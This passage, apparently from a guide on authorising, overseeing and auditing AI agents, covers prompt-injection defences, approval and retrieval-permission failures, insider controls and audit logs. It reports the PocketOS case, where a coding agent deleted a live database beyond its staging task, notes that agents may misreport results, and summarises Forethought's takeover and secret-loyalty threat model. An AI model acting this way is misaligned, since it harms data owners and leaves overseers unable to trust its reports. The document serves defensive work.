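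Token expiry does little against prompt injection, because the agent can send money to Eve within seconds of receiving a valid token. In some designs that Zhou and Zhang review, an intermediary holds the credential and carries out approved requests, so the agent has no credential to reveal.

The system should also check permissions at every tool call, because they may have changed since the last one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent that looks up customers' accounts and relies on saved authorisation decisions instead of a new decision for each request. Sensitive account functions therefore remain accessible when an attacker takes control of a scheduling component connected to the agent.

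A fresh check adds some delay. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision for a cloud service, excluding network travel time. That is small compared with the usual time for a tool call, which he puts at 200 milliseconds to several seconds.

### When a person's approval goes out of date

A person's approval can also go out of date. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a bank transfer that a user had approved on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Before the transfer went through, another authorised payment reduced the balance. The transfer still took place in all four approved cases with each of three models. When the user withdrew one transfer and approved another, the software carried out the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message, again in all four approved cases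 per model. The software did not check that the approval still held when it moved the money. The cases are few, and Deng and colleagues designed them to expose this weakness.

In the larger experiment, three models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5) each handled 100 retail tasks twice, once with the action approved and once with it rejected. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and none of the 300 rejected ones. Some of the seven unfinished cases were reasonable, such as when an agent asked for confirmation of a new price.

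The software around the models had more serious faults. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to resume 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, though it carried out none of the rejected ones. Deng and colleagues also tested 59 comparable public workflows for the automation tool n8n, and four carried out the action after the user selected Reject. In three of these, the workflow did not check which button the user had pressed. The fourth followed the path for rejected requests but wrote "Approved" in the status field. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore test whether pressing Reject stops the action. The experiments did not include prompt injection, so they do not show whether approvals withstand an attack.

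An agent can also repeat an action that the user approved only once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem in agents that retry a step or resume after a crash. Each attempt receives a new single-use token, so every token is valid. To prevent repeats, the service that issues the tokens has to count how often it has used each approval, and keep the count outside the agent's prompt.

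Delegations also need to end. The simplest method is a time limit, but a task may finish or change before the time is up, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan. Withdrawing authority from the first agent should therefore stop every agent further down the chain, which requires a record of which agent delegated to which.

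### Permissions on retrieved documents

Many AI assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. The program that indexes the collection usually has to read all of it, so the search can find passages that the person asking is not allowed to see. A claims handler who asks about recent back injuries might receive a summary of her neighbour's medical report, even though she would not have been allowed to open the file in the claims database.

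Document-level permissions prevent this if each passage keeps the access rules of the document it came from. The search then leaves out passages the requester isn't allowed to read, so the model never receives them. Filtering the model's answer is weaker, because a paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis without repeating a word of the report.

The access rules also need to be current. If the insurer copies them into the search index once a week, a handler who changes departments on Monday may be able to search her old department's files until the next copy. Zhou and Zhang note that saved search results can also remain available after a person loses access to the source. They add that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it elsewhere, so the assistant needs a separate check before it gives retrieved text to an outside service.

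In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that the model check permissions itself. They label the user, the tools and the retrieved text with permissions, and train the model to write out which permissions the request requires and which ones the user has before deciding whether to go ahead. They argue that external filters are too rigid for systems with many users and complicated permissions.

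Li and colleagues report that their models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 94.5% and 96.1% on a tool-use test, about the same as models trained on the task without the authorisation step. They also report that unauthorised requests almost never succeeded. On a reading test, their models were far more accurate than models that received only permitted documents. However, the models given filtered documents scored almost exactly as well as the untrained models, so the difference probably comes from training rather than from any harm done by filtering. The model also still receives the restricted text, which stays private only if the model makes the right decision every time, so withholding the text is safer for medical reports.

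### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A deterministic check applies fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same decision. An auditor can read the rules, and a persuasive message cannot change them. But someone has to write them in advance. A list of approved recipients will block a legitimate new one, while a rule that allows any recipient will also allow Eve.

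Uchibeke tested fixed rules in a public contest where people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, the rules allowed nearly all transfers, and 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. In 202 attempts the model itself declined to request a transfer. On the hardest level, which offered a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

In the contest, the rules held even when participants had convinced the model. But the paper describes the strict policy as granting no capabilities and setting a spending limit of zero, which would prevent the agent from moving any money. Another passage describes the policy as allowing transfers to listed recipients, so it is unclear how much legitimate work it would have permitted. Uchibeke, who founded the company that makes the system, did not measure how many legitimate tasks the agent could complete, and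 participants chose their own level. The result supports enforcing limits outside the model, but it does not show how well a usable policy would perform.

A language model can interpret requests that nobody anticipated. For example, it can recognise that Alice asked to pay Bob, even if no rule mentions either of them. But it may decide the same case differently another time, and the text that misled the agent may mislead it too.

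MetaPermit combines the two. For each tool call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions. It judges whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the user's request justifies the arguments. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. In the example with Eve, the model judges that the request does not justify the recipient, and a rule blocks the call. The agent receives the reason and can try again with Bob's account.

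Ma and colleagues tested this on 7,545 attack cases covering office work, travel, banking, shopping and other tasks. They used two openly available models and five kinds of prompt injection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Model | Control | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | None | 26.5% | 62.4% |
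| Qwen3-235B | MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | None | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.1% | 53.9% |

The benchmark counted six successful attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 with MetaPermit, but Ma and colleagues examined them and found that the agent had not carried out any of the malicious calls. The two unprotected models also differ greatly, so how much an organisation gains from the control depends heavily on the model it uses.

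The control reduced task completion mostly on more open-ended tasks. MiniMax-M2.7's completion rate on the four older sets of tasks fell only from 72.0% to 69.4%. On the open-ended tasks involving software repositories, Qwen3-235B completed 69% without the control and 19% with it. An organisation that wants an agent for open-ended work might well find that drop unacceptable.

Ma and colleagues also compared MetaPermit with a language model that answered only "allow" or "deny". Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time with either method, but MetaPermit completed more tasks, 29% against 13% on a sample with Qwen3-235B. When they submitted 50 requests 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same decision every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% for the direct verdict. The paper describes this as 31% more consistent, which is correct as a ratio. MetaPermit still changed its decision at least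 once for 58% of the requests, because the answers its fixed rules receive can vary.

Another combination, called Progent, uses a model to draft rules about tools and their arguments, then checks each call against those rules deterministically. A person has to approve any change to the rules that would give the agent more permissions. Ma and colleagues cite results in which Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on one benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

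For the claims assistant, it seems best to use fixed rules for anything the insurer can state exactly, such as payment limits and file access, and add a model that can refuse calls but never allow one the rules forbid. The model's mistakes would then waste staff time, but they could not give the assistant more permissions.

### Two cases of excess permission

In August 2025 thieves used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from the Salesforce customer databases of hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat tool that the software firm Salesloft sells for company websites. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the thieves copied the data between 8 and 18 August and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

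The thieves used stolen credentials, and no AI agent chose the wrong action, but the case still shows the danger of giving an AI tool its own standing permission. A website chat tool may need to look up the customer it is talking to, but it doesn't need to export a whole database. Comparing Drift's permissions with a user's would not have helped, because the thieves were acting as Drift and not on behalf of any user. Limits on the task, such as a maximum number of records per conversation, or tokens that worked only from Drift's own network addresses could have reduced the loss. Google's advice afterwards included giving connected applications only the permissions they need and restricting the addresses they can connect from.

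At PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, an AI agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026) that a single request deleted the live database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds.

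MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and that PocketOS eventually got its data back. According to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway said it had recovered the data, and its founder attributed the incident to an old interface, which the company has since patched.

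Crane blamed failures at two vendors. PocketOS's own token also had more authority than the task required, since work on a test copy does not need permission to delete live data. Checking the user's permissions might not have prevented the deletion, because at a small company the person who assigned the task may well have had the right to delete the database. Either a token limited to the staging environment or a Railway rule requiring a person to confirm the deletion of a live volume would have prevented it. A backup that the same token could not delete would have made recovery much easier.

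Crane also wrote that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model can produce such a list whether or not the rules influenced what it did, so the list is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the data. It does suggest that the rules existed only as instructions to the model, which Railway's systems could not enforce.

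## Limiting what administrators and insiders can do

The insurer's decision point blocks a claims handler's $2,400 payment because the permission table sets her limit at $500. An administrator who controls the table could raise the limit, let the payment through and lower the limit again. Administrators are hard to restrict because they can change the rules that limit them. The insurer can't just remove their powers, because someone has to repair the system, update its instructions and assign roles to new staff.

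Administrators' accounts are also the most valuable to steal, because a thief who has one may be able to get everyone's permissions, while stealing a handler's account gives only that handler's permissions.

### The powers that matter most

Six administrative powers can defeat the other controls on an AI system.

| Power | What one person could do with it | A check on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model weights | Take the model beyond the reach of the organisation's filters and logs | A second person confirms each copy |
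| Edit the system prompt | Delete the line that sends large claims to a supervisor | Someone else approves the exact text |
| Switch off safeguards | Let medical details into letters to third parties | A second approval and an automatic alert |
| Use a model with reduced safeguards | Get help that the normal version would refuse | Access only through a service that logs every request |
| Grant roles | Acquire any of the other powers | Nobody can grant a role to themselves |
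| Delete logs | Remove the evidence | A separate administrator runs the log store |

Companies keep models with reduced safeguards because testers need to see what a model can do when nothing blocks its answers. At the insurer, engineers might keep a copy of the assistant with its letter filter off to find out what the filter catches. The copy becomes much more dangerous if it can also read real claims.

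An administrator who can assign herself any role can in effect use every permission those roles grant. An auditor who checks only the roles she holds today will therefore underestimate what she can do.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one can complete it alone. Role-based access control can enforce this with static or dynamic constraints.

A static rule bars a prompt editor from also holding the role of prompt approver. A dynamic rule lets her hold both roles but bars her from using both in the same session or, in another version of the rule, in the same transaction.

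A session rule is much weaker than a transaction rule. Under a session rule, an editor could draft a change, sign out, sign in again as an approver and approve her own work. A transaction rule follows the change itself. For every change *c*:

author(*c*) ≠ approver(*c*)

To enforce this, the system has to store who wrote each change, because a person's active roles don't reveal what she did yesterday.

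The transaction rule suits small teams. If three people look after the assistant's instructions, a static rule might make two of them editors and one the approver, and then no change can go live while the approver is on holiday. The transaction rule lets all three do both jobs, so every change has two possible approvers.

The static rule is easier to audit because the auditor only has to read the list of role assignments. It is also safer when one person could do harm by combining two powers, even weeks apart, such as editing the prompt and deleting the log of the edits.

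Both forms depend on conditions that the rule itself doesn't enforce. A person with two accounts can be both author and approver without being detected by the system. An administrator who can edit the rule can also remove it, so the insurer needs someone else to manage the list of exclusive roles.

### Two-person control

Two-person control requires two authorised people to confirm an operation before it goes ahead. It differs from separation of duties, which assigns different steps to different people, in that both people confirm the same step and may well have the same job. An insurer that hosts its own model could require two engineers, each using their own account, to confirm the operation before anyone copies the model's weights.

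If one engineer in 100 would misuse this power, and two engineers decide independently, the chance that both would misuse it is 1 in 10,000. The protection is much weaker if the second engineer approves everything without reading it, or if the first engineer is her manager. The organisation should therefore choose the second engineer, rather than let the requester choose, and make sure that refusing carries no penalty.

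### Workstations, temporary access and emergencies

A privileged workstation is a computer that administrators use only for administrative work. It has no email and no general web browsing, so an infected attachment opened during ordinary work can't take over an administrative session. The 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends such workstations for administrators of AI systems. They help protect administrators from outside attackers but do little to stop an administrator who deliberately misuses their access.

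Time-limited elevation gives administrators extra permissions for one task and removes them when the time runs out, as just-in-time credentials do for agents. If a prompt editor needs to publish changes for two hours a week, temporary permission exposes that power for about 1.2% of the week instead of all 168 hours. Someone who steals her account could still request elevation, so another person should check the request against her assigned work before approving it.

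Emergency access skips the usual approval when waiting would cause harm. If the assistant starts sending medical reports to the wrong claimants at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the engineer on call should be able to stop it without anyone else's approval. The system should alert other staff as soon as she uses the emergency account, and on the next working day someone else should review what she did. Without that review, administrators will be tempted to use the emergency account whenever the normal process is slow.

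Emergency powers can also be narrower than normal ones. In an emergency at 2 a.m., the engineer needs to be able to switch off the letter tool or restore the last approved instructions, but not to write new ones.

### One change to the assistant's instructions

The insurer's permission table gave the prompt editor a single permission to edit the system prompt. To separate duties, the insurer replaces it with three permissions to draft, approve and publish changes. Suppose the insurer now wants the assistant to refer a claim to a supervisor whenever the medical report is more than six months old.

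1. The editor writes the new sentence in a draft and records the reason for it. She can't change the live prompt.
2. A test program runs the old and new prompts on 200 invented claims and lists the claims that the assistant handles differently. Only claims with old medical reports should appear.
3. A second person reads the new text and the test results, then approves them. The approval applies to a fingerprint of the whole prompt, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different fingerprint.
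4. A model engineer signs in from a privileged workstation and receives permission to publish for one hour. The release program publishes the prompt only if its fingerprint matches the approved one.
5. The system records every step in a tamper-evident log, in which later alterations are detectable.
6. A separate program regularly compares the live prompt with the last approved version and alerts the auditor if they differ.
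7. If the assistant then starts referring every claim to a supervisor, the engineer on call uses emergency access to restore the previous approved prompt, and the auditor reviews her decision.

The release program also has an administrator, who could remove its fingerprint check. The sixth step would reveal the removal if a different person runs the comparison. There will always be another administrator to worry about, but a dishonest colleague would need the help of each one.

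### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change in posts quoted by Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He wrote that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

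xAI's system did not require a second approval before a prompt change was published. Babuschkin instead blamed an employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and argued that the system was "working as it should" because users could read the prompts. Access to the prompts helped outsiders find the instruction, but only after it had affected Grok's answers.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In the same statement, also quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had circumvented its existing code review.

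xAI therefore had a review process by May, but its system evidently did not make review a condition of publication. The fourth step of the insurer's sequence supplies that condition. xAI did not say who made the change or give technical details, so outsiders can't check its account.

xAI made three promises in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to catch bad answers that automated systems missed.

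Problems with the first promise soon emerged. In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a 7 July software update that had brought obsolete instructions back into use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes a further post that identified the harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison points out that this line did not appear in the published history of Grok's prompts.

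xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised, so a second approval might not have prevented it. A reviewer could have approved the code without seeing which old instructions it would reactivate. The missing check was a comparison between the complete live instructions and the approved ones, as in the insurer's sixth step. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

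The July case also raises doubts about the promised monitoring. According to xAI, the update went live at about 11 p.m. and ran for 16 hours, or until about 3 p.m. the next day, before the company disabled the chatbot. The company says it noticed the bad replies in the morning, so Grok probably kept running for at least three more hours. xAI said it had since removed the obsolete code and would publish the new prompt.

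At about the same time, xAI changed the prompt on purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that new instructions told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased, and that users objected. An approval process can only ensure that a change is the one the company's leaders approved, so it can't stop a change they want.

### An authorised exception at CISA

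In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, which the agency blocked by default. CISA co-wrote much of the security guidance for AI systems. John Sakellariadis reported the uploads in Politico on 27 January 2026, and US Senator Grassley cited the article in a letter to the agency.

Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT. Coyer reported for Bloomberg Government that CISA confirmed a temporary exception to the block. According to Gulf News' *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT*, the agency's Office of the Chief Information Officer granted the exception as part of an initiative to explore AI tools. The uploaded documents were unclassified but marked "For Official Use Only", meaning they were not for public release.

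Permission to use a tool is not permission to upload every document to it. An exception can specify the person, the purpose, the permitted data and the end date, and a filter can enforce the data limit by blocking files with certain markings. In this case the uploads triggered security alerts, but the alerts evidently did not block the files. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the alerts led to a review at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

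It made sense for the parent department to carry out the review, because an office within the agency had granted an exception to the agency's head. Staff may find it hard to refuse their director's request for an exception, and harder to investigate how the director used it.

The dates are also in dispute. MeriTalk reports that CISA put Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT in mid-July, but Politico reports that his use triggered warnings as late as the first week of August. If the exception had a recorded end date, the agency could compare it with the time of each upload to see whether the director stayed within his permission or someone had failed to remove it.

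### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. The group consisted of more than 40 technology firms and other institutions, which were to use the model for cyber defence, according to Tech Brew (2026). Bloomberg reported on 21 April that people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web, the chat group's members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

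Fortune (2026), relaying the Bloomberg report, says that the group got in partly because one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had found no evidence that the access extended further.

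These accounts suggest that people got access through the contractor's environment without Anthropic's permission, and that nobody ended this access for two weeks. They don't establish exactly which control failed. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which may mean that it learned of the problem from journalists.

A restricted release depends on every organisation with access to the model keeping unauthorised people out. If each of 40 organisations has a 99% chance of doing so, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. The 99% figure is invented, but any similar figure has the same effect. A developer can reduce the risk by giving access to named people instead of whole organisations, and by checking active accounts against the list of people it approved.

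### Leaders with exclusive access

Restricting a powerful model to fewer people reduces the chance of a leak, but it can also give those people an advantage over everyone else. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that such an advantage could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country.

Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can resign, and workers can strike. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed a single leader, the leader would no longer need their cooperation.

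Forethought argues that access to the best AI is likely to become concentrated. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to develop leading models. Within a company, security concerns may lead managers to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons or breaking into computer networks. Senior executives could still demand unrestricted and unmonitored access for themselves, perhaps arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal risk. Once AI can do most AI research, the company may also need fewer researchers with access to its best models.

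A leader with exclusive access to AI could use it to plan political strategy, develop weapons or take over military systems. Forethought also worries about secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. A leader whose AI workforce builds the next generation of models could have it pass on such a loyalty without any other person knowing.

Forethought says that all of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. The argument about AI soldiers and officials also requires governments and armies to use AI widely in important jobs. Each step seems possible, but nobody has observed the combined risk, and military leaders have strong reasons to resist weapons that obey one person. The concern about executives' access needs fewer assumptions, because a chief executive can already ask for an exception to the company's rules.

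### Whether internal controls can bind an owner

An owner can usually defeat internal controls by replacing the people who operate them. If the insurer's prompt approver refuses a change, the chief executive can replace her with someone who will approve it. The change still gets the two approvals that two-person control requires, but the approvers no longer decide independently. The chief executive may also be able to declare an emergency or decide who reads the logs.

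The controls still provide some protection against an owner, because an owner's order has to pass through several people, any of whom might refuse, resign or tell the board. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development even after AI can do the work. If the chief executive could assign two AI agents to approve a change, and controlled both agents' instructions, the second approval would add no protection.

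Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It replies that some safeguards, such as terms in a contract with a government, would require other people's consent to remove. It also suggests that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The second point is plausible, but it is a guess about how leaders behave, and it offers little reassurance about a determined one. Limiting what an owner can do therefore requires someone the owner can't dismiss.

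Outside auditors can fill this role if they have enough access. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably its training code. It accepts that companies may refuse, in which case internal teams would have full access and outsiders would have less. An auditor who sees only what the company selects could miss the most important evidence, just as readers of Grok's published prompts could not have found the line that xAI later blamed. Auditors also need a way to report their findings to someone other than the chief executive.

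**Split custody** divides a power among several holders. A company could encrypt its stored weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which can unlock the weights. A chief executive who controls two holders would still need a third, who might be an outside auditor. Forethought similarly suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards.

Split custody works less well for a model in daily use. Servers need the unlocked weights to answer requests, so their administrators may be able to reach the weights without the key. The company could also lock itself out if three holders were unavailable at once. Forethought proposes storing a fingerprint of the weights in several places after training. This would reveal later tampering, but not a secret loyalty introduced during training.

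Sharing access with more people reduces the leader's advantage but makes leaks more likely, as the Mythos case suggests. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities only with several trusted parties. Where even that is too risky, it recommends letting those parties monitor how others use the model. Monitoring seems better for the most dangerous models, because an auditor can read the log of an executive's requests without being able to make such requests. But the log is also sensitive, because it may contain the model's dangerous answers.

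### The cost to research

These controls would slow down researchers as well as executives. Technical staff often fine-tune models, or train them further for a particular purpose, and Forethought notes that any fine-tuning could produce a model that no longer follows its original rules. A strict policy would therefore require approval for each run. If 50 researchers each started four runs a week and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours a week. Researchers would also lose time waiting for approval.

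Forethought suggests allowing ambiguous research by default, logging it and later comparing it with the person's official duties. Runs that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people and closer review. Allowing smaller runs by default saves time because most runs are routine, but the reviewer may discover a harmful one only after someone has used the resulting model.

The burden a control imposes also affects how long it lasts. An executive who wants to remove a slow approval process can truthfully say that it delays research, and many employees will agree. Forethought therefore recommends finding less burdensome methods before companies need them. It seems reasonable for a company with limited review time to start with rare and serious operations, such as copying weights or switching off safeguards, where an hour's wait is minor compared with the possible harm.

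## What a complete log records

An organisation that allows actions by default and reviews them later can review only what it logged. Advice to record "all use" of an AI system is too vague to follow until someone lists the events that count as use.

### Events that belong in the log

At the insurer, the list would include at least:

- prompts from staff and the assistant's answers
- documents and passages that the assistant retrieved
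- tool calls, with their arguments and results
- refused requests, with the rule that refused them
- changes to roles, permissions, safeguards and other settings
- changes to the system prompt or the model version
- attempts to read, export or delete the log itself

A refused request changes nothing in the claims system, so the log may be the only evidence that it happened. One refused request is usually a mistake, but forty in an hour from one handler's account could mean that someone has stolen it. The model version matters because the same question can produce a different answer after an update. If a claimant complains in June about a letter from March, an investigator has to know which model version and instructions produced it.

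The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend monitoring an agent's interactions with its memory. If someone plants a note there, reviewers can connect it with the later claims it affects only if the log recorded the original entry.

A complete log also records the summaries made during long tasks. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit something important. A handler might say "don't pay until the second quote arrives", and the assistant might pay early because the summary left out that instruction. A log of tool calls alone would contain the payment but not the lost instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of users' constraints.

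The paper's experiment used 240 simulated tasks, half of them with a deliberate fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval that the agent used twice. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faulty runs. Records of everything that entered or left the model's context and memory revealed 98.3%, and neither method flagged a harmless run. The researchers designed the records and also chose the faults, so the difference would probably be smaller for faults they had not anticipated.

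No settled government standard exists yet for what a complete log should record. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may update its log-management guidance, but it has set no deadlines.

### A sample record

Suppose handler 112 asks the assistant to pay a $420 towing invoice on claim 4417. The amount is within her $500 limit, so the assistant can approve the payment in her session. The gateway in front of the payment system might record this:

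| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:27 UTC |
| Recorded by | Payment gateway |
| Event | Tool call: approve payment |
| Agent | Claims assistant, version 3.2 |
| Acting for | Handler 112, session 5501, active role: claims handler |
| Task | 93 |
| Operation | 93-4 |
| Model and instructions | Model version 12; system prompt fingerprint 7c1e… |
| Arguments | Claim 4417; $420; account ending 7731 |
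| Source of the amount | Towing invoice, from outside the company, fingerprint b20d… |
| Source of the account | Details the claimant confirmed on 3 November |
| Permission | Approve payments up to $500; permission table version 17 |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Human confirmation | None; not required up to $500 |
| Result | Accepted, payment P-20981 |
| Conversation | Stored separately, fingerprint 91fa… |
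| Hash of previous record | e05b… |
| Hash of this record | 3d92… |

AU-3, an entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires six facts in an audit record. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists them as the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* gives examples, including time stamps, user or process identifiers and filenames. The insurer's record covers all six. It also contains two facts that AU-3 does not list, the permission that justified the payment and the source of each argument. An investigator needs the first to judge whether the decision was correct and the second to find out whether a false invoice caused it.

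The table combines two entries. The gateway writes the first before it forwards the call and the second when the payment system replies. If the gateway crashes between the two, the log has a request without a result, and someone can look up what happened. If the gateway wrote only after the reply, the same crash could leave a payment with no record.

If the connection fails and the assistant tries again, both attempts carry the same operation number, 93-4. An auditor can then see that both were attempts at one payment, and the payment system can block a duplicate payment.

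Microsoft's audit records for Copilot, its AI assistant, have fields for many of the same facts, including the user, the agent and its version, the model, each file the assistant used, whether it read or changed the file, and any policy that blocked it. The records contain identifiers for the prompt and the answer but not their text, which Microsoft says a separate tool attempts to retrieve. An organisation can therefore give more people access to the records than to the conversations.

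A field in the specification may be empty in practice. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* contains two sample records from December 2023. One includes a model's name without a version, and the other includes neither. An organisation should therefore check records from its own system before relying on a field.

### One identifier across systems

Several systems record parts of the payment, and the assistant might also start a second agent to read the invoice. If every system stores the same task number, an investigator can collect the whole sequence of records with one search.

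| Time | Recorded by | Sender | Acting for | Task | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:51 | Chat application | Handler 112 | – | 93 | Asked for payment of the towing invoice |
| 14:02:58 | Claims gateway | Invoice agent | Claims assistant, for handler 112 | 93 | Read the invoice |
| 14:03:27 | Payment gateway | Claims assistant | Handler 112 | 93 | Requested approval of $420 |
| 14:03:28 | Payment system | Claims assistant | Handler 112 | 93 | Approved payment P-20981 |
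| 14:20:05 | Payment system | Handler 112 | – | – | Approved payment P-20984 |

Handler 112 made the last payment herself through the ordinary payment screen, so that entry lists no agent or task number. Those empty fields distinguish her decision from the assistant's.

The "acting for" column contains the chain of delegation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents delegate without approval only if the system records the chain of grants and sets an expiry time. They describe a case in which several agents jointly approve a payment and each agent's work is in a separate log. When the payment turns out to be wrong, nobody can easily determine which agent or design choice caused the error.

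Software outside the model has to assign the task number, because a model might omit it or copy the wrong one. The receiving system also has to store it. Older payment systems may have no field for a task number. The gateway can then record the payment reference they return and use it to connect the two logs.

*AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications* (Hong, 2026) describes a system in which one task number connects the sender, the program that does the work, any approval and the result. In a live test, an agent retrieved eight entries from an equipment inventory, and the server's receipt matched the agent's evidence for that task. Hong traced one such run on a working computer from the request to the receipt. The tests that wrote data used simulated services, so the evidence for payments is weaker.

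### Four records of the same payment

People use the word "log" for records that differ in who or what writes them and in what they can establish.

| Record | Written by | Content for the $420 payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application log | The assistant's software, for its developers | The call took 0.8 seconds and needed no retry | Who authorised the payment |
| Audit log | The gateway | The sample record above | Whether the money reached the account |
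| Reasoning trace | The model | "The invoice is under the limit, so I will approve it" | Whether that was the real reason |
| Receiving system's log | The payment system | Payment P-20981 for $420 to the account ending 7731 | Why the assistant requested it |

Developers may delete or rewrite an application log when they change the software, which is reasonable for a record used to find faults. The insurer needs stricter rules for its audit log because employees and claimants may dispute its contents.

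The reasoning trace is text that some models produce before they act. It can help an investigator, for example if it includes a sentence from the invoice that nobody else noticed. But the model produces the trace the same way it produces its answers, and the trace can be wrong in the same ways.

### Why an agent's account needs independent evidence

Suppose the assistant tells the handler that it has paid the invoice. This might be true, or the assistant might have misread an error as a success or never requested the payment. An entry in the payment system's own log distinguishes the first case from the other two, because the system creates that entry only when it approves a payment.

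An assistant can also report a failure when the action succeeded. Hong points out that after an interrupted request, the receiving service may have completed the action while the agent is still waiting for confirmation. A handler who believed the report might pay again.

In the TechRadar article that criticised the October 2026 incident practices, Mitiga's chief operating officer recommends treating an agent's account of itself as "a claim, not evidence". He also objects that the practices list four layers to monitor (the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network) but omit identity systems, where agents receive and use their credentials. Identity systems keep records that the agent does not write. That makes the records useful to an insurer that rents its assistant, because the vendor may hold every other record of what the agent did.

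The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. Documents need the same caution, because an invoice can falsely state that it came from the insurer's own accounts department. The gateway should therefore label each document's source when it arrives, rather than rely on the document's text.

The payment system's log is independent evidence that the system paid $420 at the assistant's request, but it doesn't show whether the towing company did the work or why the assistant requested the payment. To explain the request, an investigator also needs the gateway's record of the inputs.

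### Testing whether the log is complete

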